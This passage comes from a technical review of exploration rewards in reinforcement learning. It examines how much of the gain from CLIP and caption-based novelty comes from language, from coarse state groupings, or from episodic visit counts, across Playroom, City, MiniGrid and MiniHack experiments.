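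The Playroom captions suit the tasks well. The lift task rewards the agent for holding an object, and the caption changes when the agent picks something up. An engineer writing a caption program for another purpose might have left out that change.

Tam and colleagues compared the following intrinsic rewards, which build on NGU's distance to an episodic memory and on RND's distillation error:

| Name | Input to the reward | Pretrained encoder |
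|---|---|---|
| NGU | Images, through features trained to predict actions | None |
| NGU with ImageNet features | Images | Classifier of labelled photographs |
| LSE-NGU | Images | CLIP or ALM image encoder |
| Lang-NGU | Oracle captions | BERT, or CLIP or ALM text encoder |
| RND | Images | None |
| Lang-RND | Oracle captions | None |
| Network distillation | Images or oracle captions | ALM |
| Language distillation | Images, with oracle captions to predict | None |

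BERT is a language model trained on text alone. The two tests in the table that directly address the competing explanations use Lang-RND and language distillation, which contain neither CLIP nor any other pretrained encoder. They show whether good captions are useful descriptions of states, but not whether CLIP's image embeddings are a good substitute for captions.

### Captions in place of images

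Lang-RND is RND with the caption instead of the image as input to both networks. All images with the same caption earn the same reward, which fades for all of them together, so the agent can no longer collect a new reward by looking at the same bed from another angle.

This agent learned the lift task 33% faster than RND on images. It had already solved the put task by the time RND on images was starting to learn it.

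Tam and colleagues take this as evidence that a coarser set of states helps. The result fits that explanation, but captions also come from the simulator's true state and name the object in the agent's hand. Lang-RND's representation was therefore both more compact and more relevant to the task, so we cannot tell from its success which property mattered.

### Shuffling the captions

A better test keeps the coarseness and removes the meaning. It starts from language distillation, in which a network looks at an image and tries to predict the oracle's caption. The reward is high when the network finds the true caption unlikely:

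$$r^i_t = -\log p(\ell_t \mid o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the image, $\ell_t$ is the oracle's caption, and $p$ is the probability the network assigns to that caption. A caption with a probability of 0.01 gives a reward of 4.6, and one with a probability of 0.9 gives 0.1. As the network gets better at describing familiar scenes, the reward for them approaches zero.

For the shuffled version, Tam and colleagues replaced the oracle with a fixed rule that assigns captions to images without regard to their content. They built the rule in four steps:

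1. They trained an agent with language distillation and recorded how often each caption occurred along its path.
2. They passed the images from this agent's experience through a fixed random network that outputs a single number per image.
3. They cut the number line into intervals, one per caption, and chose the boundaries so that each interval held the same share of images as its caption had in step 1.
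4. They labelled every image with the caption of its interval.

If 5% of the original captions were "You are holding a mug", then 5% of the images still get that caption, but the random network's output now determines which ones. Images whose outputs fall in the same range share a caption, so the images in a group look somewhat alike. One group might contain mostly dark views, with and without a mug.

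The original and shuffled versions of language distillation use the same captions at the same frequencies, and both train a network to predict a caption from an image. If language distillation worked only because its targets are discrete, few, or unevenly distributed, the shuffled version should work equally well.

The version with shuffled captions learned the lift task faster than RND on images, but it failed on put and find, and language distillation outperformed it. In the terms used above, the shuffled captions are compact but probably not sufficient. A coarse grouping seems to help on the easiest task regardless of what it groups together, while the harder tasks need groups that match what is happening in the room.

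This is the best evidence that meaning matters, though it calls for some caution. On the find task, the shuffled agent's published settings, including the weight of the intrinsic reward, are identical to those of language distillation. On lift and put, it has its own settings. This suggests that nobody tuned the shuffled agent separately for find, and the wrong weight can make an exploration reward useless. This problem doesn't affect the shuffled agent's failure on put.

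The shuffled grouping is also a weak baseline, because it reduces each image to one random number, which is about as uninformative as a visual grouping can be. The experiment shows that captions beat an arbitrary grouping, but it doesn't compare them with a good grouping made without language, such as clusters of features from an image-only encoder.

Caption length may also matter. The log-probability of a sentence is a sum over its words, so a scene with many objects, and hence a long caption, can bring a larger reward than an almost empty one. Language distillation may therefore draw the agent towards cluttered views, where there are things to pick up or find. Shuffling removes this pull because it attaches the long captions to arbitrary views. If the pull explains part of the difference, that part of the benefit comes more from rewarding views with many objects than from grouping similar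 situations.

### How much of CLIP's gain ImageNet features already give

In City, Tam and colleagues kept the NGU reward and changed only the representation in its memory. The table gives the mean number of squares reached over five runs, with its standard error. The last column divides each mean by the mean for NGU's own features.

| Representation in memory | Squares reached | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
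| None (random actions) | 60 ± 0.5 | 0.7 |
| NGU's own learned features | 83 ± 6.9 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet features | 111 ± 10.6 | 1.3 |
| CLIP embeddings of images | 153 ± 7.1 | 1.8 |
| ALM embeddings of images | 162 ± 5.6 | 2.0 |
| CLIP embeddings of oracle captions | 225 ± 8.9 | 2.7 |
| ALM embeddings of oracle captions | 241 ± 9.0 | 2.9 |
| True coordinates | 346 ± 3.2 | 4.2 |
| True map square | 539 ± 3.5 | 6.5 |

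Replacing NGU's own features with CLIP's image embeddings adds 70 squares. ImageNet features add 28, or 40% of that gain, though the standard errors are large enough that the true share could easily be a quarter or a little over half. Compared with random actions, ImageNet features add 51 squares and CLIP adds 93, which makes the share 55%. So roughly half of the improvement comes from having any competent image encoder. CLIP's remaining lead of 42 squares over ImageNet features is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

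Language does not account for all of those 42 squares, however. The ImageNet encoder has about as many parameters as the CLIP and larger ALM encoders, but ImageNet contains only about 1.3 million photographs, against CLIP's 400 million. ImageNet's labels are also words, but each photograph has a single category rather than a full caption. The comparison therefore varies both the amount of data and the amount of text per image.

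Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained CLIP and the caption-free DINO on the same 10 million images with the same architecture. On ImageNet, a simple classifier reached about 66% accuracy with either encoder's features. They then looked for pairs of images that one encoder placed close together and the other placed far apart. Pairs that were close only in CLIP tended to show the same type of object or the same written text, while pairs that were close only in DINO shared colours and styles. Captions therefore change which images lie close together, even when the training images are the same.

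*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) provides similar evidence. In CLIP, a single feature responds to images of car accidents, crashed planes and cartoon collisions, while DINOv2, a later version of DINO, has separate features for visual details such as crumpled metal. The comparison uses the published encoders, so it does not control for training data.

Neither study trained an agent to explore. Liu and colleagues connected their two encoders to a language model and asked it questions about images. CLIP was clearly better at reading text, with 47.5% correct against 40.0%, but the two were about equal on most other questions. City has no signs that distinguish locations, so better reading would not help an agent much there. Comparing the data-matched encoders in City would be a good test, because the difference in squares reached would measure the effect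 of captions alone.

### What the captions and the coordinates add

With oracle captions instead of images, the agent using CLIP reached 225 squares, 72 more than with CLIP's image embeddings. This gain was as large as the gain from using CLIP's image embeddings instead of NGU's own features. Captions probably did better because the image embeddings still change with details that the captions leave out. The daylight fades over an episode and the view changes with every turn of the head, but the caption of a fire hydrant stays the same. In Playroom, agents learned at comparable speeds with image and caption embeddings, which suggests that CLIP's image embeddings are a good substitute for captions indoors and a poorer one in City.

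Even the captions did far worse than coordinates, which is not surprising because the score in City depends only on where the agent has been. Tam and colleagues acknowledge that coverage does not require understanding scenes, although they argue that exploring meaningfully does. City tests whether seeking semantic novelty also spreads an agent across a map. Evidence that it helps with tasks has to come from Playroom.

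Of the two agents with access to their true position, the one given only its map square covered 56% more ground than the one given its exact coordinates. When the memory stores only the square, all other squares are equally far away, so the reward depends only on how often the agent has visited each square. The score also counts squares. A coarser description can therefore help a great deal without any language, provided that its groups of positions have the right size and shape for the goal.

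### Learning speed in Playroom

LSE-NGU and Lang-NGU were more sample-efficient than NGU, meaning they needed less experience to reach the same level of performance. Sample efficiency improved by 50 to 70% on lift and put and by 18 to 38% on find. These ranges cover several encoders and both kinds of input, not just CLIP images. Within 40,000 learning updates, nearly all these agents learned to look directly at objects and hold them, whereas NGU needed at least 60,000 to do so as often.

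The encoders differ most clearly on the find task. ImageNet features helped somewhat on lift and put but slowed the agent down on find. Tam and colleagues' explanation is that an ImageNet classifier learns to name one object per photograph, which suits a task about one object, whereas a room in the find task contains many objects, which captions describe better than single labels do. Generally better image features would explain this result less easily than the one in City, although the difference in training data could also be responsible.

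Network distillation was also faster than RND, by 41% on the find task, but it was run only with the small ALM encoder. The evidence for CLIP image embeddings comes only from the LSE-NGU runs in Playroom and one row of the City table. ALM did about as well as CLIP wherever both were tested, so the benefit does not seem to depend on using OpenAI's model.

The size of the gains also depends on how good the baseline was. Tam and colleagues searched for a suitable weight $\beta$ for each agent, and for NGU on lift and put they arrived at 0.00000031. NGU pays about 10 per step when all ten stored neighbours lie at the typical distance. At that rate, a whole episode of 600 steps would add

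$$600 \times 10 \times 0.00000031 \approx 0.002$$

to a task reward of 1. This estimate assumes that the baseline's reward was not normalised, and the study mentions normalising the NGU reward only for the versions with pretrained encoders. The baseline then behaved almost like an agent without any intrinsic reward, presumably because novelty in its own features did not help. The gain of 50 to 70% is still real, but it says more about CLIP-like novelty against almost no novelty reward than against a strong rival.

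### Frozen features without captions

CLIP's embeddings are also stable, while NGU's own features keep changing during training. To test whether this stability explained the gains, Tam and colleagues froze the feature network from a fully trained NGU agent and used it to reward a new agent from the start.

The new agent learned no faster than ordinary NGU, and possibly more slowly. Its frozen features came from Playroom images, so neither stable features nor training on images from the environment is enough to speed up learning. Tam and colleagues suggest that the frozen features may even hurt at the start by directing the agent to the wrong parts of the image. They conclude that the gains come from pretraining on captioned images. The experiment supports this only in part, because it doesn't show whether the captions or the number of images made the difference.

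They also note that encoders of this kind are weaker on scenes with many objects, which may be why the gains on the find task were smaller. CLIP and ALM learned from real photographs, so the method should work best in realistic 3D worlds. They expect larger gains in photorealistic environments such as Matterport3D, a collection of scanned buildings, than in their own simulations. Games such as Atari's would probably need an encoder adapted to them. They leave open how detailed the captions should be and whether captions should depend on the task.

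### Descriptions as bare labels

Mu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions*, removed the meaning in a different way. They worked in MiniGrid and in MiniHack, a set of tasks based on the dungeon game NetHack. Both provide true messages about the current state, such as "go to the red door" or "you kill the minotaur!", so they didn't need an image encoder. Many messages have nothing to do with the goal. A MiniGrid task needs about 6 to 12 of the 652 possible messages.

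They added the messages to two existing methods. NovelD pays the agent for moving from a familiar state to a less familiar one:

$$r^i_t = \max\big(N(s_t) - \alpha N(s_{t-1}),\, 0\big)$$

$N$ is the novelty of a state as measured by RND, $\alpha$ is a constant, and the agent gets the reward only on its first visit to a state in an episode. L-NovelD adds a second reward of the same form for the message. In the other method, AMIGo, a teacher network sets the agent goals of increasing difficulty. These goals are grid positions in the original version and messages in the language version, L-AMIGo.

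Across 13 tasks, the language version of AMIGo did 47% better than the original, and L-NovelD, the language version of NovelD, did 85% better than NovelD. The gains were larger in bigger worlds, which have more positions but hardly any more messages. In the smallest of three versions of one MiniGrid task, NovelD scored 0.88 and L-NovelD 0.90. In the largest, NovelD scored 0.00 and L-NovelD 0.88. One would expect this pattern if much of the gain came from the coarser description.

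Mu and colleagues then replaced each message with an arbitrary identifier, so that "go to the red door" became 1 and "go to the blue door" became 2. L-NovelD did about as well as before. L-AMIGo did 32% better with the real messages than with the identifiers, so it made some use of the words. Mu and colleagues conclude that language helps in these tasks mainly by grouping states, and that the finer relations between messages matter less.

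This is consistent with the shuffled-caption result because the two experiments remove different information. The shuffle keeps the sentences but changes which images share one. The identifiers leave every group intact and hide only how the groups relate, for example that two of them concern doors. Together, the results suggest that it matters a good deal which states count as the same, and much less how similar the groups are.

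CLIP embeddings place every image at a graded distance from every other instead of sorting images into groups, so the reward depends on the kind of relation that L-NovelD did not need. If CLIP's distances are small within a situation and large between situations, they reproduce the useful grouping, and the finer gradations may add little. Otherwise, the grouping is lost. Neither experiment settles this for CLIP, because both used perfect descriptions.

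Mu and colleagues also found two problems with relying on descriptions alone. L-NovelD did worse in every environment without its ordinary state-based reward, since messages can be rare and the agent needs some incentive to move around until it meets one. An agent that received a fixed reward for every message, new or old, did worse than an agent with no intrinsic reward, because it kept triggering the easiest message, for instance by walking into the nearest wall.

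### Exploration in 3D worlds in 2026

The expectation about photorealistic buildings is still open, although researchers now train curious agents in such places. *Remember to be Curious* (2026) used 800 scanned scenes from Habitat-Matterport 3D, but its reward contains no semantic features. While the agent moves, the training system builds a 3D model of the scene out of small coloured blobs, a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting. Before each new image arrives, the system renders what the model predicts from the new camera position. It then blurs and shrinks the predicted and real images and computes their mean squared difference $e_t$:

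$$r^i_t = \begin{cases} r_{\text{new}} & \text{if } e_t > \tau \\ r_{\text{old}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent receives $r_{\text{new}} = 0.5$ when the difference exceeds the threshold $\tau$, and a small penalty when the model already accounts for the view. The policy takes DINOv2 features as input to help the agent interpret what it sees, but the reward does not use them. The study does not compare this reward with one based on CLIP.

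This reward is computed in pixels, an approach that earlier work had found to perform badly. It works here because the 3D model handles changes in viewpoint geometrically. If the agent turns around in a room it has already seen, the model can render the new view, so the turn brings no reward. Tam and colleagues had wanted language to provide this invariance to viewpoint.

Memory was essential. When the 3D model kept only the last 64 frames, the agent wandered without going far. With an older curiosity method, which predicts features and keeps no lasting model of the scene, it spun in place or got stuck. The full agent, which sees only ordinary colour images after training, had observed 56.5% of the reachable surfaces in new scenes after 256 steps. The best method that builds an explicit map, which also had a depth sensor, had observed 52.7%. After 1,024 steps, the figures were 74.9% and 74.6%.

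The agent also learned later tasks well. After 110 million steps of curiosity and 8 million steps with a task reward, it collected more apples and found more target views than an agent trained on the task reward alone for 118 million steps. But the method needs the camera's position and depth images during training, and it assumes that nothing in the scene moves. Geometry may make semantic novelty unnecessary for covering a building, but the method would struggle with Playroom's lift and put tasks because a static 3D model cannot represent objects being moved.

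*TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026) also relies on geometry. It looks for holes in the set of visited places, meaning regions the agent has gone around without entering, and sends the agent back to their edges to look for a way in. It found the goal in 167 of 189 two-dimensional test worlds, compared with 152 for Go-Explore, the method it extends. A version for 3D indoor scenes explores using only depth images.

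*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards within one framework, in which the agent also learns a model of its world. On visual tasks that combine familiar elements in new ways, rewards that used both episodic and lifetime novelty transferred best to new tasks. Tam and colleagues did not combine the two, and their CLIP results cover only episodic novelty.

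## How much of the gain comes from CLIP and how much from counting visits

CLIP's contribution is harder to isolate in MiniGrid than in Playroom or City because FoMoRL's reward also depends on an episodic visit count. Gupta and colleagues compared FoMoRL only with RIDE, which uses the same count but a different embedding. Later experiments tested the parts of the reward separately and found that, in mazes of connected rooms, the count and the view of the grid used to compute the reward mattered at least as much as CLIP.

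### Nine tasks with image input

Both agents learned with IMPALA, an algorithm that gathers experience from many copies of the environment at once. The policy and the reward module each received the agent's partial view as a colour image.

Six of the nine tasks were MultiRoom mazes, in which closed doors connect a chain of rooms and the goal is in the last one. The name MultiRoom-N7-S4 means seven rooms, each at most four tiles across. An episode allows 20 steps per room. One of these mazes also contains a noisy TV, which is a ball that changes colour. In KeyCorridor, the agent has to find a key and unlock the room that contains a ball. In ObstructedMaze, the keys are inside boxes.

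| Task | Return, RIDE | Return, FoMoRL | Frames to converge, RIDE | Frames to converge, FoMoRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5x5 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 5M | 2.5M |
| MultiRoom-N7-S4 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 15M | 7M |
| MultiRoom-N7-S4, noisy TV | 0.70 | 0.74 | 20M | 19M |
| MultiRoom-N10-S4 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 10M | 6M |
| MultiRoom-N7-S8 | 0 | 0.59 | – | 29M |
| KeyCorridorS3R3 | 0 | 0.90 | – | 18M |
| ObstructedMaze-2Dlh | 0 | 0.96 | – | 45M |
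| MultiRoom-N10-S10 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| MultiRoom-N12-S10 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

FoMoRL did better than RIDE on six of the nine tasks. Its mean return was 0.63 against RIDE's 0.34, which Gupta and colleagues report as an improvement of "over 86%". Where FoMoRL succeeded, it came close to the best possible score. *An Evaluation Study of Intrinsic Motivation Techniques applied to Reinforcement Learning* (Andres, Villar-Rodriguez and Del Ser, 2022) gives the optimal average return as 0.77 for MultiRoom-N7-S4, 0.65 for N7-S8 and 0.90 for KeyCorridorS3R3.

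Three tasks account for most of FoMoRL's advantage over RIDE. Summed over all nine tasks, FoMoRL's returns exceed RIDE's by 2.63, and 2.45 of that comes from N7-S8, KeyCorridor and ObstructedMaze, where RIDE scored zero. On the four tasks both agents solved, FoMoRL's mean return was only 6% higher. The margin on each is at most 0.09, and the means were published without any measure of spread, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Its advantage in speed is clearer, since FoMoRL needed about half as many frames as RIDE on two of the four tasks.

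How to interpret the 86% therefore depends on why RIDE scored zero. RIDE's policy is probably not the reason, because FoMoRL's policy learned from the same kind of image. Gupta and colleagues blame RIDE's embedding network, which failed to learn a useful representation from partial colour images.

Raileanu and Rocktäschel had used a simpler input for RIDE in MiniGrid, with three whole numbers for each tile giving the type of object, its colour and whether a door is open. With this input, RIDE reached the last room of the twelve-room maze, where it scored zero with images. They chose MiniGrid partly because it has no visual input, which let them study exploration separately from vision. RIDE can learn from images in other environments, and it did as well as an established curiosity method on small greyscale frames from *VizDoom*.

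The experiment does show that a pretrained encoder has a practical advantage when only images are available, because the agent does not have to learn one while it explores. But this advantage might not come from CLIP's knowledge of language. Gupta and colleagues checked that CLIP can match MiniGrid images to suitable captions but did not try another frozen encoder in the reward.

### A wider view for the reward

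Neither agent learned anything in the two largest mazes. Gupta and colleagues found from the training logs that FoMoRL's agent was collecting reward inside its small field of view. It moved from cell to cell and opened a door only when one came into sight, which used up most of the episode before it could reach the goal.

They then gave the reward module an image of the whole grid and left the policy with its partial view. FoMoRL scored 0.63 with ten rooms after 22 million frames and 0.64 with twelve rooms after 24 million. With partial images, it had needed 29 million frames for seven rooms, which were also somewhat smaller.

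The wider view probably helps because it makes local movement less rewarding. A step or a turn changes most of the agent's own view, but in a picture of the whole maze it only moves or rotates one small triangle, so the embedding should change less.

RIDE did not get the same help, so these two scores don't measure CLIP's advantage over a learned embedding. The full image is also privileged information, because it shows rooms the agent has not entered. A simulator can supply it during training, and the finished policy runs without it. Getting that image for a robot in a real building would take something like a camera in every room.

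### RIDE with symbolic input

Andres and Del Ser re-examined RIDE and FoMoRL in *Fostering Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning with Pretrained Foundation Models*. They point out that it is unclear whether the original FoMoRL experiments used the visit count and, if so, how they computed it from images. In their experiments, Andres and Del Ser computed RIDE's reward from symbols and FoMoRL's from images. Both policies received partial symbolic observations and learned with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The visit count also used partial symbolic observations, even when the reward module received the whole grid.

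The table gives the number of steps, in millions, until the agent reached the optimal policy. A dash means that learning failed.

| Task | RIDE, partial view | FoMoRL, partial view | RIDE, full view | FoMoRL, full view | RIDE, full view, no count | FoMoRL, full view, no count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom-N7-S4 | 1.53 | 4.03 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 3.19 | 14.92 |
| MultiRoom-N7-S8 | – | – | – | 2.80 | – | 11.89 |
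| MultiRoom-N12-S10 | – | – | – | 4.06 | – | 25.32 |
| KeyCorridorS3R3 | 6.82 | 5.29 | 2.07 | 5.13 | 5.27 | 7.12 |
| KeyCorridorS4R3 | – | 17.06 | 7.92 | 8.15 | 11.95 | – |
| ObstructedMaze-2Dlh | 39.03 | 19.92 | 29.02 | 16.53 | 24.76 | 15.54 |

With symbolic input and a partial view, RIDE solved KeyCorridorS3R3 and ObstructedMaze, two tasks where it had scored zero with images. It also learned the small seven-room maze more than twice as fast as FoMoRL. Much of the original gap therefore seems to come from RIDE's poor performance with images in that setup, although the two studies also used different learning algorithms.

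### Separating the embedding, the view and the count

Dividing one column by another gives the speed-up from a single change. In the next table, a value of 2 means the change halved the number of steps, and a value below 1 means it slowed learning. The first two columns of numbers are for FoMoRL, and the last two compare FoMoRL with RIDE when both use the visit count.

| Task | Adding the count (full view) | Widening the view (with count) | CLIP instead of RIDE's embedding, partial view | CLIP instead of RIDE's embedding, full view |
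|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom-N7-S4 | 26 | 6.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| MultiRoom-N7-S8 | 4.2 | solved only with full view | neither solved it | solved only with CLIP |
| MultiRoom-N12-S10 | 6.2 | solved only with full view | neither solved it | solved only with CLIP |
| KeyCorridorS3R3 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| KeyCorridorS4R3 | solved only with count | 2.1 | solved only with CLIP | 1.0 |
| ObstructedMaze-2Dlh | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

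In the MultiRoom mazes, FoMoRL solved the two larger versions only with the full view, and adding the visit count made learning there four to six times faster. The count had its largest effect in the smallest maze, where FoMoRL needed 0.58 million steps with it and 14.92 million without it. The 14.92 million is odd, because the agent needed fewer steps without the count in the larger N7-S8 maze. Each setting had only three runs, so the exact ratios are unreliable. In ObstructedMaze, both methods were slightly faster without the count, but the difference is small enough to be noise.

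The strongest evidence for CLIP comes from the larger MultiRoom mazes, where RIDE failed even with the same wide view and the same visit count. Andres and Del Ser suggest that RIDE struggles because it must learn its embedding while it explores, whereas CLIP's is already trained. In KeyCorridorS3R3, RIDE was faster than CLIP with the full view. They think the greater variety of objects there helps RIDE learn to tell states apart, while frozen CLIP embeddings cannot adapt to them.

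They also conclude that FoMoRL performs better than RIDE without the visit count, citing RIDE's failures on N7-S8 and N12-S10. But RIDE also failed on those mazes with the count, so removing it cannot explain the failures. On the tasks that RIDE learned with the full view, it also learned without the count, while FoMoRL no longer learned KeyCorridorS4R3. On MultiRoom-N7-S4, dropping the count made RIDE about 3 times slower and FoMoRL 26 times slower.

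Some of RIDE's failures may also be hard to reproduce. In the 2022 evaluation, RIDE solved N7-S8 in 4.00 million steps with a partial view, although Andres and colleagues used PPO with nearly the same settings, including the same reward weight for this maze. A task marked with a dash may also have been learned in some runs. When they used smaller networks in RIDE's reward module, they listed N7-S8 and ObstructedMaze as unsolved, although two of the three runs had learned each task.

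Andres and Del Ser removed the count from FoMoRL only with the full view, so we don't know how much the count helps FoMoRL with a partial view. Changing from RIDE to FoMoRL also changes the input, the network and whether the embedding is frozen. Testing an untrained frozen network on the same images would help show how much of the effect comes from CLIP's training.

### Counting without a pretrained encoder

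The 2022 evaluation provides some of the missing comparisons. Andres and colleagues tested several rewards with and without the episodic visit count. One of them used no embedding at all, only the lifetime count reward $1/\sqrt{N(s)}$. With the episodic count added, this becomes

$$r^i_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s_{t+1})}} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{N_{ep}(s_{t+1})}}$$

The table sets these results beside FoMoRL's from 2024, again in millions of steps.

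| Reward | MultiRoom-N7-S4 | MultiRoom-N7-S8 | KeyCorridorS3R3 | ObstructedMaze-2Dlh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime count | 0.93 | – | – | – |
| Lifetime count × episodic count | 0.76 | 2.77 | 3.99 | 33.17 |
| RND | 3.83 | – | 10.83 | – |
| RND × episodic count | 1.41 | 3.60 | 4.31 | 18.54 |
| RIDE distance | 4.71 | – | 11.44 | 39.68 |
| RIDE distance × episodic count | 2.49 | 4.00 | 6.63 | 30.88 |
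| FoMoRL, partial view | 4.03 | – | 5.29 | 19.92 |
| FoMoRL, full view | 0.58 | 2.80 | 5.13 | 16.53 |

Adding the episodic count to the plain lifetime count solved three tasks that the lifetime count alone did not. With the episodic count added, RND, whose target is a random network, beat partial-view FoMoRL on all four tasks. Full-view FoMoRL was faster than RND on three of them, but it received an image of the whole maze.

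Comparisons between studies are less reliable than comparisons within one, but these two share their main training settings and policy network. The difference in tuning should favour FoMoRL, because the 2024 study searched for a reward weight for every task, while the 2022 study mostly used weights chosen on MultiRoom-N7-S4. A pretrained image encoder therefore doesn't appear necessary for fast exploration in a grid world with symbolic observations.

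The same evaluation shows how a count can make a new reward look better than it is. Researchers had presented RIDE as an improvement on ICM, which rewards errors in predicting the next embedding, but only RIDE included an episodic count. When Andres and colleagues handled the count the same way for both, ICM was faster in most of the comparisons, although it failed more often.

The count may not be enough by itself. Replacing the CLIP distance in FoMoRL's reward with a constant leaves only $1/\sqrt{N_{ep}}$. Raileanu and Rocktäschel tested this reward, and it solved none of their tasks. However, they kept the weights they had chosen for RIDE, 0.1 or 0.5. RIDE's average reward for opening a door in MultiRoom-N7-S4 is about 0.05, while the count gives 1 for any new observation. At a weight of 0.1, an episode with 50 new observations would add at least 5 to a task reward that never exceeds 1.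 The best weight they found for their lifetime count was 0.005, so the episodic count alone might have done better with a suitable weight.

### When no observation repeats

All these visit counts depend on observations repeating exactly. MiniGrid's symbolic observations usually do, because an agent that returns to the same spot and faces the same way usually receives the same numbers. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (Henaff, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household robot whose camera films trees moving outside the window, a clock and a television. Each image is unique, so dividing by the count changes nothing.

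In MiniHack experiments, the standard version of NovelD, which rewards only the first visit to a state in an episode, failed because the observations include a step counter that made every state look new. Counting only the agent's position solved a maze but not a task that required using a magic item, while counting only the game's messages solved the item task but not the maze. Counting visits therefore requires choosing which differences between states matter, and in MiniGrid that choice is already built into the symbolic observations.

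If a camera-based robot used FoMoRL with a count of raw images, its reward would be the CLIP distance alone. The "no count" results therefore better indicate how such a robot would perform, though they also depend on a view of the whole environment.

Henaff and colleagues propose a reward called E3B that needs no exact repeats. It compares each embedding with all the earlier ones in the episode. With $e_t$ for the embedding at step $t$, the reward is

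$$r^i_t = e_t^\top M_t^{-1} e_t$$

The matrix $M_t = \lambda I + \sum_{k<t} e_k e_k^\top$ records the directions of earlier embeddings. $I$ is the identity matrix, and the small constant $\lambda$ makes $M_t$ invertible. The reward is high when the new embedding points in a direction that has been rare so far. If the embeddings of different states were orthogonal, the reward for a state after $n$ earlier visits would be $1/(n+\lambda)$, which is close to an ordinary count-based reward.

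On the four-step walk with embeddings (1, 0), (0.98, 0.20), (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) again, with $\lambda = 0.1$, E3B gives a reward of 1.27 for the slight turn, 4.72 for the door and 0.55 for the return to the first view. The reward for the return is 12% of the reward for the door, compared with 89% under FoMoRL's formula, even after dividing by the square root of the visit count. In this example, E3B uses the embeddings to reduce the reward for a repeated view, while FoMoRL relies on a separate visit count to do so.

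This also makes the quality of the embedding more important. E3B learns its embedding by predicting the agent's actions, and it outperformed the earlier methods across 16 MiniHack tasks. It did much worse when a random frozen network replaced the learned one. Henaff and colleagues did not try CLIP, but their formula accepts any embedding, so using CLIP in it would directly test whether CLIP can replace the count. LSE-NGU works on a similar principle, since its memory treats similar embeddings as partial repeats. The results of Tam and colleagues in Playroom and City therefore don't depend on an exact count.

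### Episodic and lifetime novelty

FoMoRL's reward resets every episode, which suits MiniGrid because each episode has a new maze. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) tests how much resetting matters by comparing lifetime and episodic rewards in a MiniHack maze with lava walls, using different numbers of training maps. The lifetime reward was $1/\sqrt{N}$ for each position, and the episodic reward was 1 for the first visit to a position in an episode. The table shows the mean task reward over five runs.

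| Number of maps | Lifetime reward | Episodic reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| A new map every episode | 0.00 | 0.87 |

With a single map, the lifetime reward for wrong turns gradually shrinks as the agent repeats them, which pushes it to explore further. With many maps, the same position may be a dead end in one map and the goal in another. By the time it is the goal, the agent may have visited it so often that it no longer earns any novelty reward.

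The episodic reward has a different weakness. Suppose an agent has time to explore only one of several equally long corridors in each episode, and just one leads to the goal. Every corridor gives the same episodic reward, so the agent has no incentive to try a different one in the next episode. In a fixed map of this general kind, the agent scored 0.96 with the lifetime reward and 0.10 with the episodic reward.

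The choice of features can reverse the result. When Henaff and colleagues counted the game's messages instead of positions, the lifetime reward scored 0.99 in ever-changing mazes and the episodic reward scored 0.59. The message "The door opens!" means progress in every maze, unlike a pair of coordinates. A CLIP embedding of the agent's view is probably more like a message than a position, because an open door looks much the same wherever it is. A lifetime reward based on CLIP, such as network distillation with a CLIP target, might therefore work in new mazes too.

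This would probably not hold for a picture of the whole grid. Andres and Del Ser note that lifetime methods such as RND struggle to distinguish states within one episode when they receive the full state, because the differences between episodes are much larger. The full view that helped FoMoRL could therefore hurt a lifetime reward.

Multiplying the two kinds of reward was more robust in these experiments. The product scored between 0.83 and 0.99 on four tasks, including those where one kind alone had failed. In photorealistic buildings, multiplying E3B by RND did better than RND alone but worse than E3B alone. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the map never changes, the combination nearly matched RND. Adding the rewards helped less in MiniHack, probably because the lifetime part shrinks during training until the episodic part dominates the sum. FoMoRL could also be multiplied by a lifetime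 reward, but neither FoMoRL study tried it.

### What the agent can remember

An exploration reward can lead an agent to useful observations that its policy may be unable to use later. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) combines two episodic rewards, E3B and NovelD, with five kinds of recurrent network and one network without memory. In MysteryPath, the agent must find an invisible path by trial and error, returning to the start after each wrong step. In MemoryS13, it must look at an object and later choose the matching branch of a junction, so guessing succeeds half the time. The table gives success rates over ten runs for three of the networks.

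| Policy network | MysteryPath, no bonus | MysteryPath, E3B | MemoryS13, no bonus | MemoryS13, E3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent network | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| GatedDeltaNet, a newer one | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.97 |

In MysteryPath, the same exploration bonus barely helped the LSTM but nearly quadrupled the success rate of GatedDeltaNet. Finding the path is useful only if the network can remember many steps of it. MemoryS13 requires the agent to remember a single fact, which the LSTM could do once the bonus had encouraged it to look at the object. In a third task, the environment showed a sequence of symbols regardless of what the agent did, so there was nothing to seek out and the bonus made almost no difference.

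The effect of E3B also depended on the extrinsic reward. When Malegaonkar and colleagues rewarded the agent for each step of progress along the hidden path, E3B lowered the success rate of four of the five recurrent networks. When they rewarded it just as often for re-entering familiar tiles, the agents without a bonus almost always failed, and E3B brought the two best networks back to about the level they had reached with a sparse reward. An exploration bonus can therefore still help when rewards are frequent, if those rewards don't teach the agent what it needs to remember.

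The two FoMoRL studies also differ in their policy networks. Gupta and colleagues used one with an LSTM, while Andres and Del Ser used one without recurrent memory. Neither study varied its policy network, so we can't tell from them how much of FoMoRL's success or failure depended on it.

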